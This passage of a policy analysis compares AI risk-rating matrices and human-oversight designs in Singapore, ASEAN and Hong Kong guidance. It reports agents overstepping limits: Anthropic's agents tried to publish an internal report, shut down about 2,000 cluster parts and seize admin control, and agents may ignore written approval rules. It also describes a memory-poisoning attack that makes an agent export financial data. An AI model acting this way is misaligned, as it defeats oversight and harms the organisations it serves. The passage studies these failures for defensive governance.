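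| Impact | Sensitive data | Access to personal or confidential data, especially if the agent keeps it between sessions |
| Impact | External systems | The ability to leak data to outside systems or overload them |
| Impact | Scope of actions | Permission to change data as well as read it, or a wide range of tools |
| Impact | Reversibility | Actions that are hard to undo, such as signing a contract |
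| Likelihood | Autonomy | Freedom to plan the work instead of following a set procedure |
| Likelihood | Task complexity | Many steps, or difficult analysis at each step |
| Likelihood | External systems | Exposure to untrusted content that may contain malicious instructions |
| Likelihood | Outside supplier | Limited ability to see or control what the agent does |
| Likelihood | System complexity | Several agents that interact or make decisions together |

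IMDA's January version did not include the last two factors. Reversibility is now part of impact, whereas PDPC had mentioned it only in a footnote as a separate consideration.

The list gives an assessor much more guidance than the 2020 text did, and an organisation can check most of the factors before the agent acts. But it shows only what makes harm more or less likely, without units, cut-offs or a rule for combining the factors. The probabilities remain hard to rate in advance. For example, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's own agents tried to publish an internal report on a public site after an upload failed, to shut down processes across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster, and to take full administrative control when asked to set up read-only billing access.

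IMDA lists an agent's autonomy as a factor in likelihood, but it also explains that autonomy depends mainly on the agent's instructions and on how much humans are involved. A company that counts human involvement when it rates autonomy could fall into the same circular reasoning as if it rated risk after human checks. The company should rate autonomy by the agent's instructions alone, which is how IMDA describes the factor in its list.

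The framework does include one figure with two axes. One is autonomy, and the other is *action-space*, the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow. IMDA's example is an agent for software engineers:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Lists files, but needs approval to read one | Browses the web and changes files, with approval at each step or a fixed procedure |
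| More autonomy | Reads any file to diagnose a problem, but changes nothing | Browses the web, writes code and releases it independently |

This grid looks like PDPC's matrix, but both of its axes describe the agent's design, so the organisation sets them and doesn't have to estimate them. Neither axis covers the consequences of a mistake, so an agent in the bottom right cell could be working on a hobby website or on a hospital's patient records.

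### Limits before oversight

IMDA advises organisations to restrict an agent's powers before they decide who should watch it. They can limit it to the tools and data its task requires, make it follow a fixed procedure, and run it in an isolated environment with a way to take it offline. An agent should also have no greater permissions than the person who authorises it.

Limits that software enforces are better than limits that exist only in the agent's instructions, because an agent told not to search the web may still do so if it has a search tool. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study of an open-source personal assistant, warns that agents may bypass or "forget" a written rule to ask for approval. It suggests testing this by asking the agent to "clean up the folder" and checking that it waits for approval before deleting anything.

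A limit applies to every action, even when nobody is watching. It can also reduce the severity of harm when nobody can estimate its probability. In one of the May case studies, Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin, and the hardware blocks anything outside the agent's authority. If salaries came to S$1 million and the margin were 5%, the transfer could not exceed salaries by more than S$50,000, however many mistakes the agent made. The cap would not stop the agent from underpaying someone, so the company would need another check for that.

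IMDA then asks the organisation to judge whether the residual risk is tolerable, sensibly before it turns to human checks.

### Where a human has to approve

A checkpoint is a point at which an agent must stop for human approval. IMDA gives examples for each of its four triggers:

| Trigger | IMDA's examples |
|---|---|
| High stakes | Editing sensitive data, or making a final decision in healthcare or law |
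| Irreversible action | Deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments |
| Unusual behaviour | Choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median |
| A limit set by the user | Buying something above a chosen price |

The checkpoints for high-stakes and irreversible actions depend on severity, so they apply even when an error is very unlikely. In effect, IMDA has chosen human-in-the-loop for the top left cell of the matrix (high severity, low probability), which PDPC left open. Only the checkpoint for unusual behaviour depends much on probability, and nobody has to estimate that probability beforehand because the evidence appears while the agent is working.

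Irreversibility alone is too broad a trigger for human approval. Nobody can unsend an email, but a customer service agent that sends 500 routine replies a day should not need approval for each one. It makes more sense to require approval for irreversible actions that could do serious harm, and to check samples of the rest.

Checkpoints on single actions can also miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. In the OpenClaw case study, IMDA describes an attacker who plants two instructions in an agent's long-term memory at different times. One is to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report, and the other is to export any such collection to an external backup. Each looks reasonable alone, but together they make the agent send the company's financial data to the attacker. A checkpoint on the export would help only if the approver could see what data was being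 sent and where.

IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear. For a complicated task, a person can edit the agent's plan before it starts. For a high-risk action, the organisation can require a written reason for approving or rejecting it. If no approver is available, the agent should not act. The travel company would therefore need someone on call, since the last seats may sell while the agent waits.

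### Dayos's three tiers

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells business automation, gives the clearest example of rating by type of action. It built an agent to handle its own staff's IT help requests and scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
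| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the user's confirmation; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Repairing a failed connection between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Releasing software, changing security settings or permissions | Nothing |

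Dayos plans to reconsider the ban in Tier 3 as safeguards improve.

Dayos did not score probability, which is understandable for a new agent with no record. The biweekly audits could now provide an error rate for each type of request. If password resets went wrong far more often than access requests, Dayos would have a reason to treat them differently.

A Tier 1 action such as a password reset can also cause harm that nobody can undo. Someone can reset the password again, but if the agent resets it for an impostor, the impostor may copy confidential files before the next audit. Asking the user to confirm the reset doesn't prevent this, because the impostor would be the one confirming it.

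### CodeBuddy and GovTech

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, set approval rules for CodeBuddy, an agent that plans, writes, tests and releases code for its engineers. The defaults depend on the type of action:

| Action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Read files | No approval |
| Edit files | Approval, valid for that session |
| Run a command on the computer | Approval, permanent for that project or command |
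| Request something from the network | Approval |
| Use an external tool | Rules to allow, ask or deny, with an extra check when a new tool server first connects |

Users and organisations can also adjust the permissions to suit each project. A prototype without access to live systems may justify looser rules than a project that handles passwords or customer data. CodeBuddy explains complex commands and any side effects in plain language so that the engineer knows what they are approving.

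How long an approval lasts matters as much as whether the agent has to ask for one. An engineer who approves a command once may be approving hundreds of later uses that nobody will review individually. Commands can do at least as much damage as file edits, yet their approval lasts longer. Tencent's CodeBuddy partly makes up for this with automatic monitoring. It can ask again if a previously approved command returns with a suspicious addition, such as an instruction to write an unexpected file.

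GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, controlled the risk of coding agents by introducing them in stages. From October 2025 it gave them only to its own employees, only for low-risk systems and without connections to external tools. During this phase it built central logging and tested its safeguards. It then began extending the agents to developers in other agencies, with outside contractors to follow. A phased launch lets an organisation observe how often an agent fails while the possible harm is still small, which is probably the best available substitute for a probability estimate.

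GovTech also found that the agents asked people for approval too often, so it let users run them in a *sandbox*, an isolated space where the agents can carry out some commands without constantly asking.

### Approval fatigue

People who receive many approval requests tend to stop reading them. This makes automation bias a bigger problem with agents, because one agent can send the same person dozens of requests in an afternoon.

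Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, measured the effect with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. By those figures, a single task as long as the tour group's rebooking would wear out an approver who had to check every step.

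An automated check that uses an AI model to block risky actions stopped 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six that it allowed, so adding their decisions would have raised the total to 943 (89.6%).

These figures come from Anthropic, which was promoting the automated check as its new default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real engineer. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the check blocks harmless commands, which an organisation would need to know to assess its full drawbacks. But the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is what one would expect from fatigue.

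In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Many of those rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach, so they don't show that people catch 39% of harmful plans. Still, the difference suggests that people pay more attention to one substantial question than to a long series of small ones. Approving a plan can't replace later checkpoints, because the agent may depart from the plan.

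IMDA's May update suggests monitoring how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond, but planting errors, as Anthropic did, tests their oversight more directly.

If a model checks and approves an action and no person is supervising, the action is human-out-of-the-loop under PDPC's definitions, however good the model is. The organisation should treat the model's check as a way to lower the risk, and decide separately where it needs a person. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

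### Three designs for the same task

The travel company could have staff approve every action, approve only the three irreversible ones, or monitor the agent and interrupt it when something goes wrong. The comparison below assumes a 1% chance of error per action, with a loss of S$20 from a reversible error and S$5,000 from an irreversible one. Apart from one catch rate, the figures are invented:

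- A person who approves all 50 actions spends S$1 worth of time on each and catches 14% of errors, roughly the share in Anthropic's experiment.
- A person who approves only three actions spends S$5 on each and catches 60% of errors.
- A supervisor costs S$10 per task and stops half of the reversible errors but only 20% of the irreversible ones.

| Design | Cost of staff time | Expected harm that remains | Total |
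|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | S$0 | S$159 | S$159 |
| Approve every action | S$50 | S$137 | S$187 |
| Approve only irreversible actions | S$15 | S$69 | S$84 |
| Monitor and interrupt | S$10 | S$125 | S$135 |

Requiring approval for every action is the most expensive design, costing more than no oversight. Better reviewers would not justify checking the 47 reversible actions, because that costs S$47 and could prevent at most S$9.40 of harm. The case for requiring approval only for irreversible actions doesn't depend much on the assumption that reviewers catch 60% of errors. If they caught only 14% there too, the total would be about S$153, still slightly less than with no oversight.

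This design depends on the company sorting the actions correctly. If one of the 47 "reversible" actions could strand a passenger, it would add about S$50 of expected harm without anyone checking it. The approver may also miss the agent's earlier errors. If the agent misread a passenger's name at the fifth step, the ticket purchase at the 48th may look normal. The request should therefore show the original booking next to the proposed ticket.

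Monitoring would have to stop more than half of the irreversible errors to do better than selective approval. That is unlikely because, as in high-speed trading, the agent can finish a harmful action before a supervisor reacts. IMDA acknowledges this problem, and also that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale.

The company could give the supervisor more time by delaying each purchase for ten minutes, if the airline will hold the seat. It could also use software to monitor the agent. IMDA suggests automatic alerts for events such as repeated failed attempts to use a tool. Minor alerts would be left for a scheduled review, while serious ones would pause the agent until a person had reviewed the alert.

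For the rebooking task, the best arrangement is probably human approval for the three irreversible actions, automatic monitoring of the other 47, and occasional audits of completed tasks. If the agent could only search and hold seats, the expected harm from all 50 actions would be about S$10 per task, and the company could reasonably rely on monitoring and audits alone.

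## How ASEAN, Hong Kong and other Asian guidance reuse the matrix

In February 2024, digital ministers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) endorsed the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. The guide reproduces Singapore's matrix almost unchanged and adds three risk tiers that do not fit it. Hong Kong's privacy regulator has also drawn on Singapore's Framework, but it matches risk to human oversight along a single scale instead of a grid.

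### What ASEAN copied

The ASEAN guide is voluntary and covers "traditional AI" in commercial, non-military uses. It has the same four parts as the Framework, and its part on human involvement has the title PDPC chose in 2020.

ASEAN's matrix has the same four cells as PDPC's, with severity of harm on the vertical axis and probability on the horizontal one. Like PDPC, ASEAN leaves each sector to define harm and decide how to rate it. It also copies the three levels of human involvement and the example of investors who all follow the same stock-picking algorithm. ASEAN moves PDPC's extra factors (the nature of the harm, its reversibility and the feasibility of human involvement) from a footnote into the main text, along with the examples of high-speed trading and driverless vehicles.

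ASEAN mentions the Framework in the introduction to its guide and credits Singapore's self-assessment guide for the risk assessment template in the annex. It gives no credit next to the grid, so a reader could easily assume ASEAN devised the method.

ASEAN reworded the axes. PDPC's matrix covers harm to the person or organisation that a decision is about, while ASEAN's covers harm to "users and individuals involved in the AI system lifecycle". ASEAN defines a user as someone who interacts with an AI system or service and can be affected by its decisions. A rejected loan applicant fits this definition, but a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car arguably doesn't. ASEAN can't have meant to leave pedestrians out, because elsewhere it gives injuries to them as an example of unsafe AI. An organisation should therefore rate the harm to bystanders too, as it should under the Framework.

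### What ASEAN added to the rating

ASEAN gives organisations more help with rating harm than PDPC did. It suggests considering the effect on people's lives and livelihoods, the integrity of markets, privacy, how long the harm would last and how reversible it would be. "Livelihoods" would cover the income that a driver loses to a ride-hailing algorithm, which Grab's test of "harm to life" does not cover. "Integrity of markets" would cover investors who never used the stock-picking algorithm but lose money because of it.

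These factors all describe how bad a harm would be, so they don't help an organisation estimate how likely it is. Reversibility appears both in the rating and among the extra factors to consider afterwards, so an organisation may count it twice.

ASEAN also asks how many people the system affects or could affect. This matters because a bank that wrongly blocks 0.1% of payments could harm ten people a day or a thousand, depending on how many payments it handles. But the matrix has no place for this number, and ASEAN doesn't explain how it should change the rating. An organisation using the matrix could record the number next to the cell.

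ASEAN suggests that healthcare will probably have a lower threshold for severity than online shopping, so a hospital would rate some harms as severe that an online shop would not. This is safer than letting each sector measure harm against its own worst case, as PDPC's text allows.

In the same passage, ASEAN encourages organisations to give special consideration to vulnerable and marginalised groups, whereas PDPC had kept its questions about vulnerable people separate from the matrix. ASEAN also asks companies to consider differences in local norms and digital maturity between countries. A chatbot may mislead many more people in a country where few have used one than in a country where customers are suspicious of it.

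ASEAN's risk assessment template corrects a weakness in the Singaporean original. Singapore's question 3.1 allowed a rating of probability or severity alone, but ASEAN asks for both and leaves space for the answer.

But the template covers harm to "users or developers and deployers", which includes the company itself. A company should leave its own losses out of the rating, as with Singapore's matrix.

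### Rubber-stamping and self-driving cars

PDPC required that a human in the loop have enough information to make a decision. ASEAN adds that the person should take the time to assess each recommendation rather than accept it for efficiency's sake. It warns of "rubber stamping", where a reviewer gets so used to clicking "approve" on an accurate system's outputs that they miss an occasional error.

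Accuracy can make a system harder to review because errors become rare. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a reviewer checks 200 cases a day, the reviewer will see an error about once a week. ASEAN also suggests considering whether the AI's output is the only input to the decision or one of several. A doctor who also has a scan, a blood test and the patient's account has more chances to notice that the AI is wrong.

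Even with this warning, an organisation would have to plant errors to find out whether its own reviewers are rubber-stamping. ASEAN does recommend recording system and user behaviour at every level of human involvement, and these logs could show how often and how quickly people approve the AI's outputs.

ASEAN also replaced PDPC's GPS example of human-over-the-loop with a car in "full self-driving" mode, whose driver must keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. This example fits the definition much better because the car acts by itself and the driver can take over. But the driver is often the person who bought the car, so it remains unclear whether a customer can count as the overseer.

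### Three tiers on four cells

To link the cells to human involvement, which PDPC's general grid does not do, ASEAN added three tiers:

| Tier | Systems it covers | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Low severity and low probability of harm | Minimal; the system may work autonomously |
| Medium risk | Not defined by severity or probability | Full or supervisory control, depending on the system and industry |
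| High risk | High severity "and/or" high probability of harm | Careful evaluation and a high degree of human control |

Because of the "and/or", a decision is high risk if its probability rating, its severity rating or both are high. That covers three of the four cells, and the low-low cell is minimal risk, so no cell is left for medium risk.

The high-risk tier also becomes very large. If decisions were spread evenly over the grid and both cut-offs were at 0.5, three quarters of them would be high risk. With both cut-offs at 0.2, the share would be 96%. An organisation that sets low cut-offs to avoid missing serious harm would therefore treat almost everything as high risk.

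Suppose an online shop's recommender often suggests products that customers don't want. The harm is trivial but likely, so under ASEAN's guidance the recommender is high risk and needs a high degree of human control. Yet ASEAN's example of human-out-of-the-loop is a recommendation algorithm that acts without anyone approving its choices. PDPC avoided this contradiction in its food shop example by looking only at severity.

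The self-driving car doesn't fit well either. A crash can kill, so the car is high risk however rarely it crashes. ASEAN wants humans to control high-risk systems so that the systems can't make decisions with dangerous outcomes on their own. But a self-driving car steers and brakes on its own, and the driver can only intervene afterwards or at the last moment.

The ASEAN guide's tiers are clearer than PDPC's guidance on harm that is unlikely but severe, because they always class a rare but fatal error as high risk. The guide also recommends human-in-the-loop where severity and probability are both high, which restores the pairing that PDPC dropped after 2018.

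### Charitable readings of the tiers

ASEAN may have meant "and" where it wrote "and/or", because its recommendation for human-in-the-loop mentions only systems with high severity *and* high probability. On this reading, high risk would cover one cell, and the two mixed cells would be medium risk. The self-driving car would fit this reading, because medium-risk systems may have supervisory control. But the shop's recommender would still need at least a supervisor.

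ASEAN may instead have had a finer scale in mind. If each axis had three values (low, medium and high), the grid would have nine cells. One would be minimal risk, five would be high risk because they have at least one high rating, and the other three would be medium risk. Every tier would then cover at least one cell, with the definitions unchanged. However, the recommender would still be high risk because its errors are highly probable, and the grid ASEAN printed has only two values on each axis.

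On a third reading, an unwanted product suggestion is too trivial to count as harm. The recommender would then have a low probability of harm, however often its suggestions were unwanted, and would be minimal risk.

| Reading | Recommender with frequent, trivial errors | Self-driving car with a supervising driver |
|---|---|---|
| As written | High risk | High risk |
| "And" instead of "and/or" | Medium risk | Medium risk |
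| Three values on each axis | High risk | High risk |
| Trivial errors are not harm | Minimal risk | High risk |

The last reading comes closest to explaining both examples, if a supervising driver counts as a high degree of human control. It also fits ASEAN's decision to let each sector define harm. But it doesn't work for minor but real harms. A wrongly blocked card payment that costs a customer S$1 worth of time is a harm, and a bank whose system wrongly blocks many payments would have to control it as strictly as a system that could kill somebody.

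An organisation following the guide should probably keep ASEAN's high rating for unlikely but severe harm. For likely but minor harm, it makes more sense to ask whether people can ignore the error or easily correct it. The guide is voluntary, so the organisation can depart from the tiers and record why.

### The six cases in the guide

ASEAN published six cases with its guide. Four of them discuss human involvement, but none of the six places a decision in a cell of the matrix or names one of the three levels of oversight.

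Aboitiz, a Philippine conglomerate, assesses risk before developing an AI system and again before deploying it, focusing on the impact on individuals. EY, a professional services firm, rates each model as high, medium or low risk, but it considers areas such as data, privacy, ethics and compliance instead of probability and severity. Both use the result to decide how much human oversight a system needs, though the cases don't include an example of such a decision.

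Singapore's National AI Office rates the language model products that government teams build by what they do and who uses them, rather than by the matrix's probability and severity of harm. It considers a product riskier if it retrieves facts than if it helps with language or productivity, and riskier if the public uses it than if only officials do. These factors are much easier to assess before launch than a probability of harm, but they don't measure how bad an error would be. A public chatbot that gives library opening hours would be rated riskier than an internal tool that summarises files on child abuse, although an error in a summary could do far more damage.

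As its main example of a response to higher risk, the office expects teams to test public products against attacks and limit how many queries a user can send. These measures also aren't human oversight, but people do approve the products themselves. A team can experiment freely, but it needs approval from a central group before it tests a product with outside users and again before full release.

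The adaptive learning system used by Singapore's Ministry of Education comes closest to human-over-the-loop oversight. It recommends exercises to students, while teachers follow their progress on a dashboard, step in when necessary and add their own recommendations. The ministry also receives monthly reports on whether the system's accuracy is above a set threshold.

The other two cases are about the Indonesian app Gojek, which uses AI to allocate promotions, and UCARE.AI's hospital bill predictions, which had already appeared in Singapore's compendium. All six organisations set up these practices before the guide came out, so their cases can't show whether it changed what anyone did. Three of the six are Singaporean, so they are weak evidence that the method suits the rest of the region.

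### Fong's assessment

A few months after the guide's release, Kristina Fong, an economist at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, reviewed it in *From Paper to Practice* (2024). She welcomed its emphasis on human involvement, including the idea that people should be able to take over when an AI system causes harm. She thought a voluntary guide suited a region whose governments differ widely in their capacity to regulate, but warned that being voluntary could also make it ineffective.

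Fong's main practical concern was cost. Large companies spend more on compliance in total, but small ones spend more per employee. If a risk assessment cost S$10,000, a firm with ten employees would spend S$1,000 per employee, and a firm with 1,000 would spend S$10. Small firms may also have to hire outside consultants, and specialists are scarce. She cites an estimate that the Asia-Pacific region is short of 2.7 million cybersecurity workers.

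ASEAN had anticipated part of this concern. It acknowledged that a central governance body may be too burdensome for small companies and suggested that they focus on managing the risks such a body would address. They would not need a committee, but they would still need someone who can assess the risks.

Fong suggested classifying risks by relative harm, as Thailand and the EU have proposed or done, so that companies could introduce safeguards in stages. She also suggested classifying risks by how much sensitive data a system collects, or starting with industries such as finance and healthcare.

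The guide's tiers can't serve this purpose as ASEAN wrote them, because a small firm can't use them to decide what to do first if nearly every system is high risk. Correcting the "and/or" would also make the guide less work to follow, because the firm could spend its limited staff time on the few systems that might do serious harm.

Fong also argued that the guide concentrates on prevention and that governments should give more attention to legal remedies for people AI has already harmed. An organisation that underrates a harm in the matrix has less to fear where victims can't sue. But she noted that some ASEAN countries lack the basic laws and institutions these remedies would need.

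### Other Southeast Asian countries

ASEAN encourages governments to refer to the guide when they write their own policies. By mid-2024, according to Fong, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had specific policies on AI governance, ranging from voluntary guidelines for businesses in Indonesia to attempts at mandatory standards in Thailand. Several other countries had mentioned AI governance in broader digital plans.

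Fong found that these national plans were partly aligned with the ASEAN guide, but this isn't evidence that they borrowed the matrix. The guide's principles, such as fairness and transparency, also appear in UNESCO and EU documents that ASEAN consulted, so a country could share all of them without using a probability-severity matrix.

### The 2025 supplement on generative AI

The *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI* (2025) supplements the 2024 guide with recommendations on systems that produce text, images and other content. It is for policymakers, whereas the 2024 guide is mainly for organisations that build or use AI. The recommendations cover nine areas, including data, testing, security and incident reporting.

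The practices in the 2024 guide still apply unless the supplement specifies otherwise. A company that uses a chatbot therefore still starts from the grid and its tiers, although they were designed for AI that classifies, predicts or recommends. The company has to decide what counts as the "decision" when a chatbot answers a question. The Non-Profit Working Group on AI raised this problem about Singapore's text in 2019.

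Rating the probability of harm is also harder for generative AI. ASEAN notes that these systems can give inconsistent results and that people use them in a wider range of situations. It also concludes that too little research exists to assess their wider effects on society rigorously and comprehensively. A company could still rate a narrow use, such as drafting replies about late deliveries, because it can test the drafts and count the errors.

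The supplement recommends that ASEAN develop regional guidelines for building and deploying generative AI, with room for each sector to adapt them. Those guidelines would be a good place to correct the tiers.

### Hong Kong's single scale

Hong Kong's Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD) borrowed less from Singapore. PCPD says it based its *Guidance on the Ethical Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) on principles and guidance from several governments and international bodies, including Singapore's. The references include the 2020 Framework and the self-assessment guide. PCPD's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published in June for organisations that buy AI systems from others, also lists the Framework.

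Neither document contains the grid. Both ask organisations to consider the probability, severity and duration of an AI system's impact, along with the sensitivity, volume, quality and security of the personal data it uses. The organisation then places the system on a scale from lower to higher risk, much like the line in PDPC's infographic:

- At the low end, the system may be human-out-of-the-loop.
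- In the middle, PCPD suggests "human-in-command", where people oversee the system and intervene when necessary.
- At the high end, the system should be human-in-the-loop.

PCPD's "human-in-command" is close to Singapore's "human-over-the-loop". But Kandikatla and Radeljić use "human-in-command" for their highest level of human control, so a company that works with both schemes should check which meaning a document uses.

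The 2024 document also has a better checklist of harms than Singapore's. PCPD lists financial, bodily and psychological harm, discrimination, loss of control over personal data and lack of autonomy. PDPC's 2018 list omitted discrimination and privacy.

The scale avoids ASEAN's mistake because a frequent but trivial error doesn't make a system high risk, but it is less clear about rare but severe errors. In 2024, PCPD described a system as high risk if, in certain instances, it has a high likelihood of causing severe and lasting harm that the organisation cannot adequately mitigate. A system that might kill one patient in a million does not obviously meet this description.

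| Harm | Singapore, 2020 | ASEAN, 2024 | Hong Kong, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely and minor | Organisation decides | Minimal human intervention | Out of the loop |
| Likely but minor | Organisation decides; out of the loop in the food shop example | High degree of human control | Out of the loop, or in command if the risk is not negligible |
| Unlikely but severe | Organisation decides | High degree of human control | Unclear |
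| Likely and severe | Organisation decides | In the loop | In the loop |

PCPD partly makes up for this by giving examples of uses that may carry higher risk. In 2021, it listed real-time biometric identification, automated credit decisions, and decisions about employment or eligibility for welfare or public services. In 2024, it added AI-assisted medical imaging and therapies. A hospital can therefore recognise its imaging system as a candidate for human-in-the-loop oversight even if the system rarely makes mistakes.

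### Mitigation and cost in Hong Kong's method

Hong Kong's method can become circular in the same way as Singapore's. PCPD lists the adequacy of mitigation measures as a factor in the risk assessment, and describes human oversight as a key mitigation measure. It also notes that a fully autonomous system may be riskier than one that only makes recommendations. The first rating should therefore leave out human oversight.

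Under the PCPD's guidance, organisations may also consider human-in-command if human-in-the-loop is not practicable or not cost-effective. Taken literally, this could apply to a high-risk system whose owner finds human approval too expensive. However, one principle in the 2021 guidance is that human intervention should always be an option for high-risk uses. An organisation could reasonably treat approval as the normal requirement for these systems and supervision as the minimum.

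After choosing its safeguards, the organisation has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In 2021, PCPD asked for this risk to be as low as reasonably practicable and proportionate to the benefits for stakeholders. In 2024, it raised the standard, so that the potential benefits must significantly outweigh the risk. Neither version explains how to compare benefits to one group with harm to another, such as faster loans for most applicants and wrongful refusals for a few.

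PCPD's 2021 guidance suggests that organisations sort AI uses with a traffic light system before rating them. Red uses are too risky to allow, amber uses need a stringent assessment, and green uses can go ahead without one. The red category gives organisations the option of not using AI, which Singapore's matrix lacks. In slides from January 2026, Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office (2026) similarly presented a guideline for generative AI with an "unacceptable" tier above high risk.

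PCPD wants to ensure that human oversight is "not just a gesture". Reviewers should stay aware of automation bias, be able to interpret the AI's output, and have the authority to veto its recommendations. The 2024 document adds that organisations that buy their AI may need to ask the supplier for explanations, because staff can't usefully review a result if only the supplier knows how the system produced it.

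Hong Kong's guidance also gives outsiders more opportunity to question a rating. PCPD recommends that organisations disclose the results of their risk assessments unless this would reveal commercially sensitive information. It also suggests that people of different backgrounds may need to take part in the assessments to identify unjust bias. The guidance gives rejected applicants no right to see the assessment, and companies can decide for themselves what is commercially sensitive. But a company that expects to publish its rating has more reason to make sure the rating is defensible.
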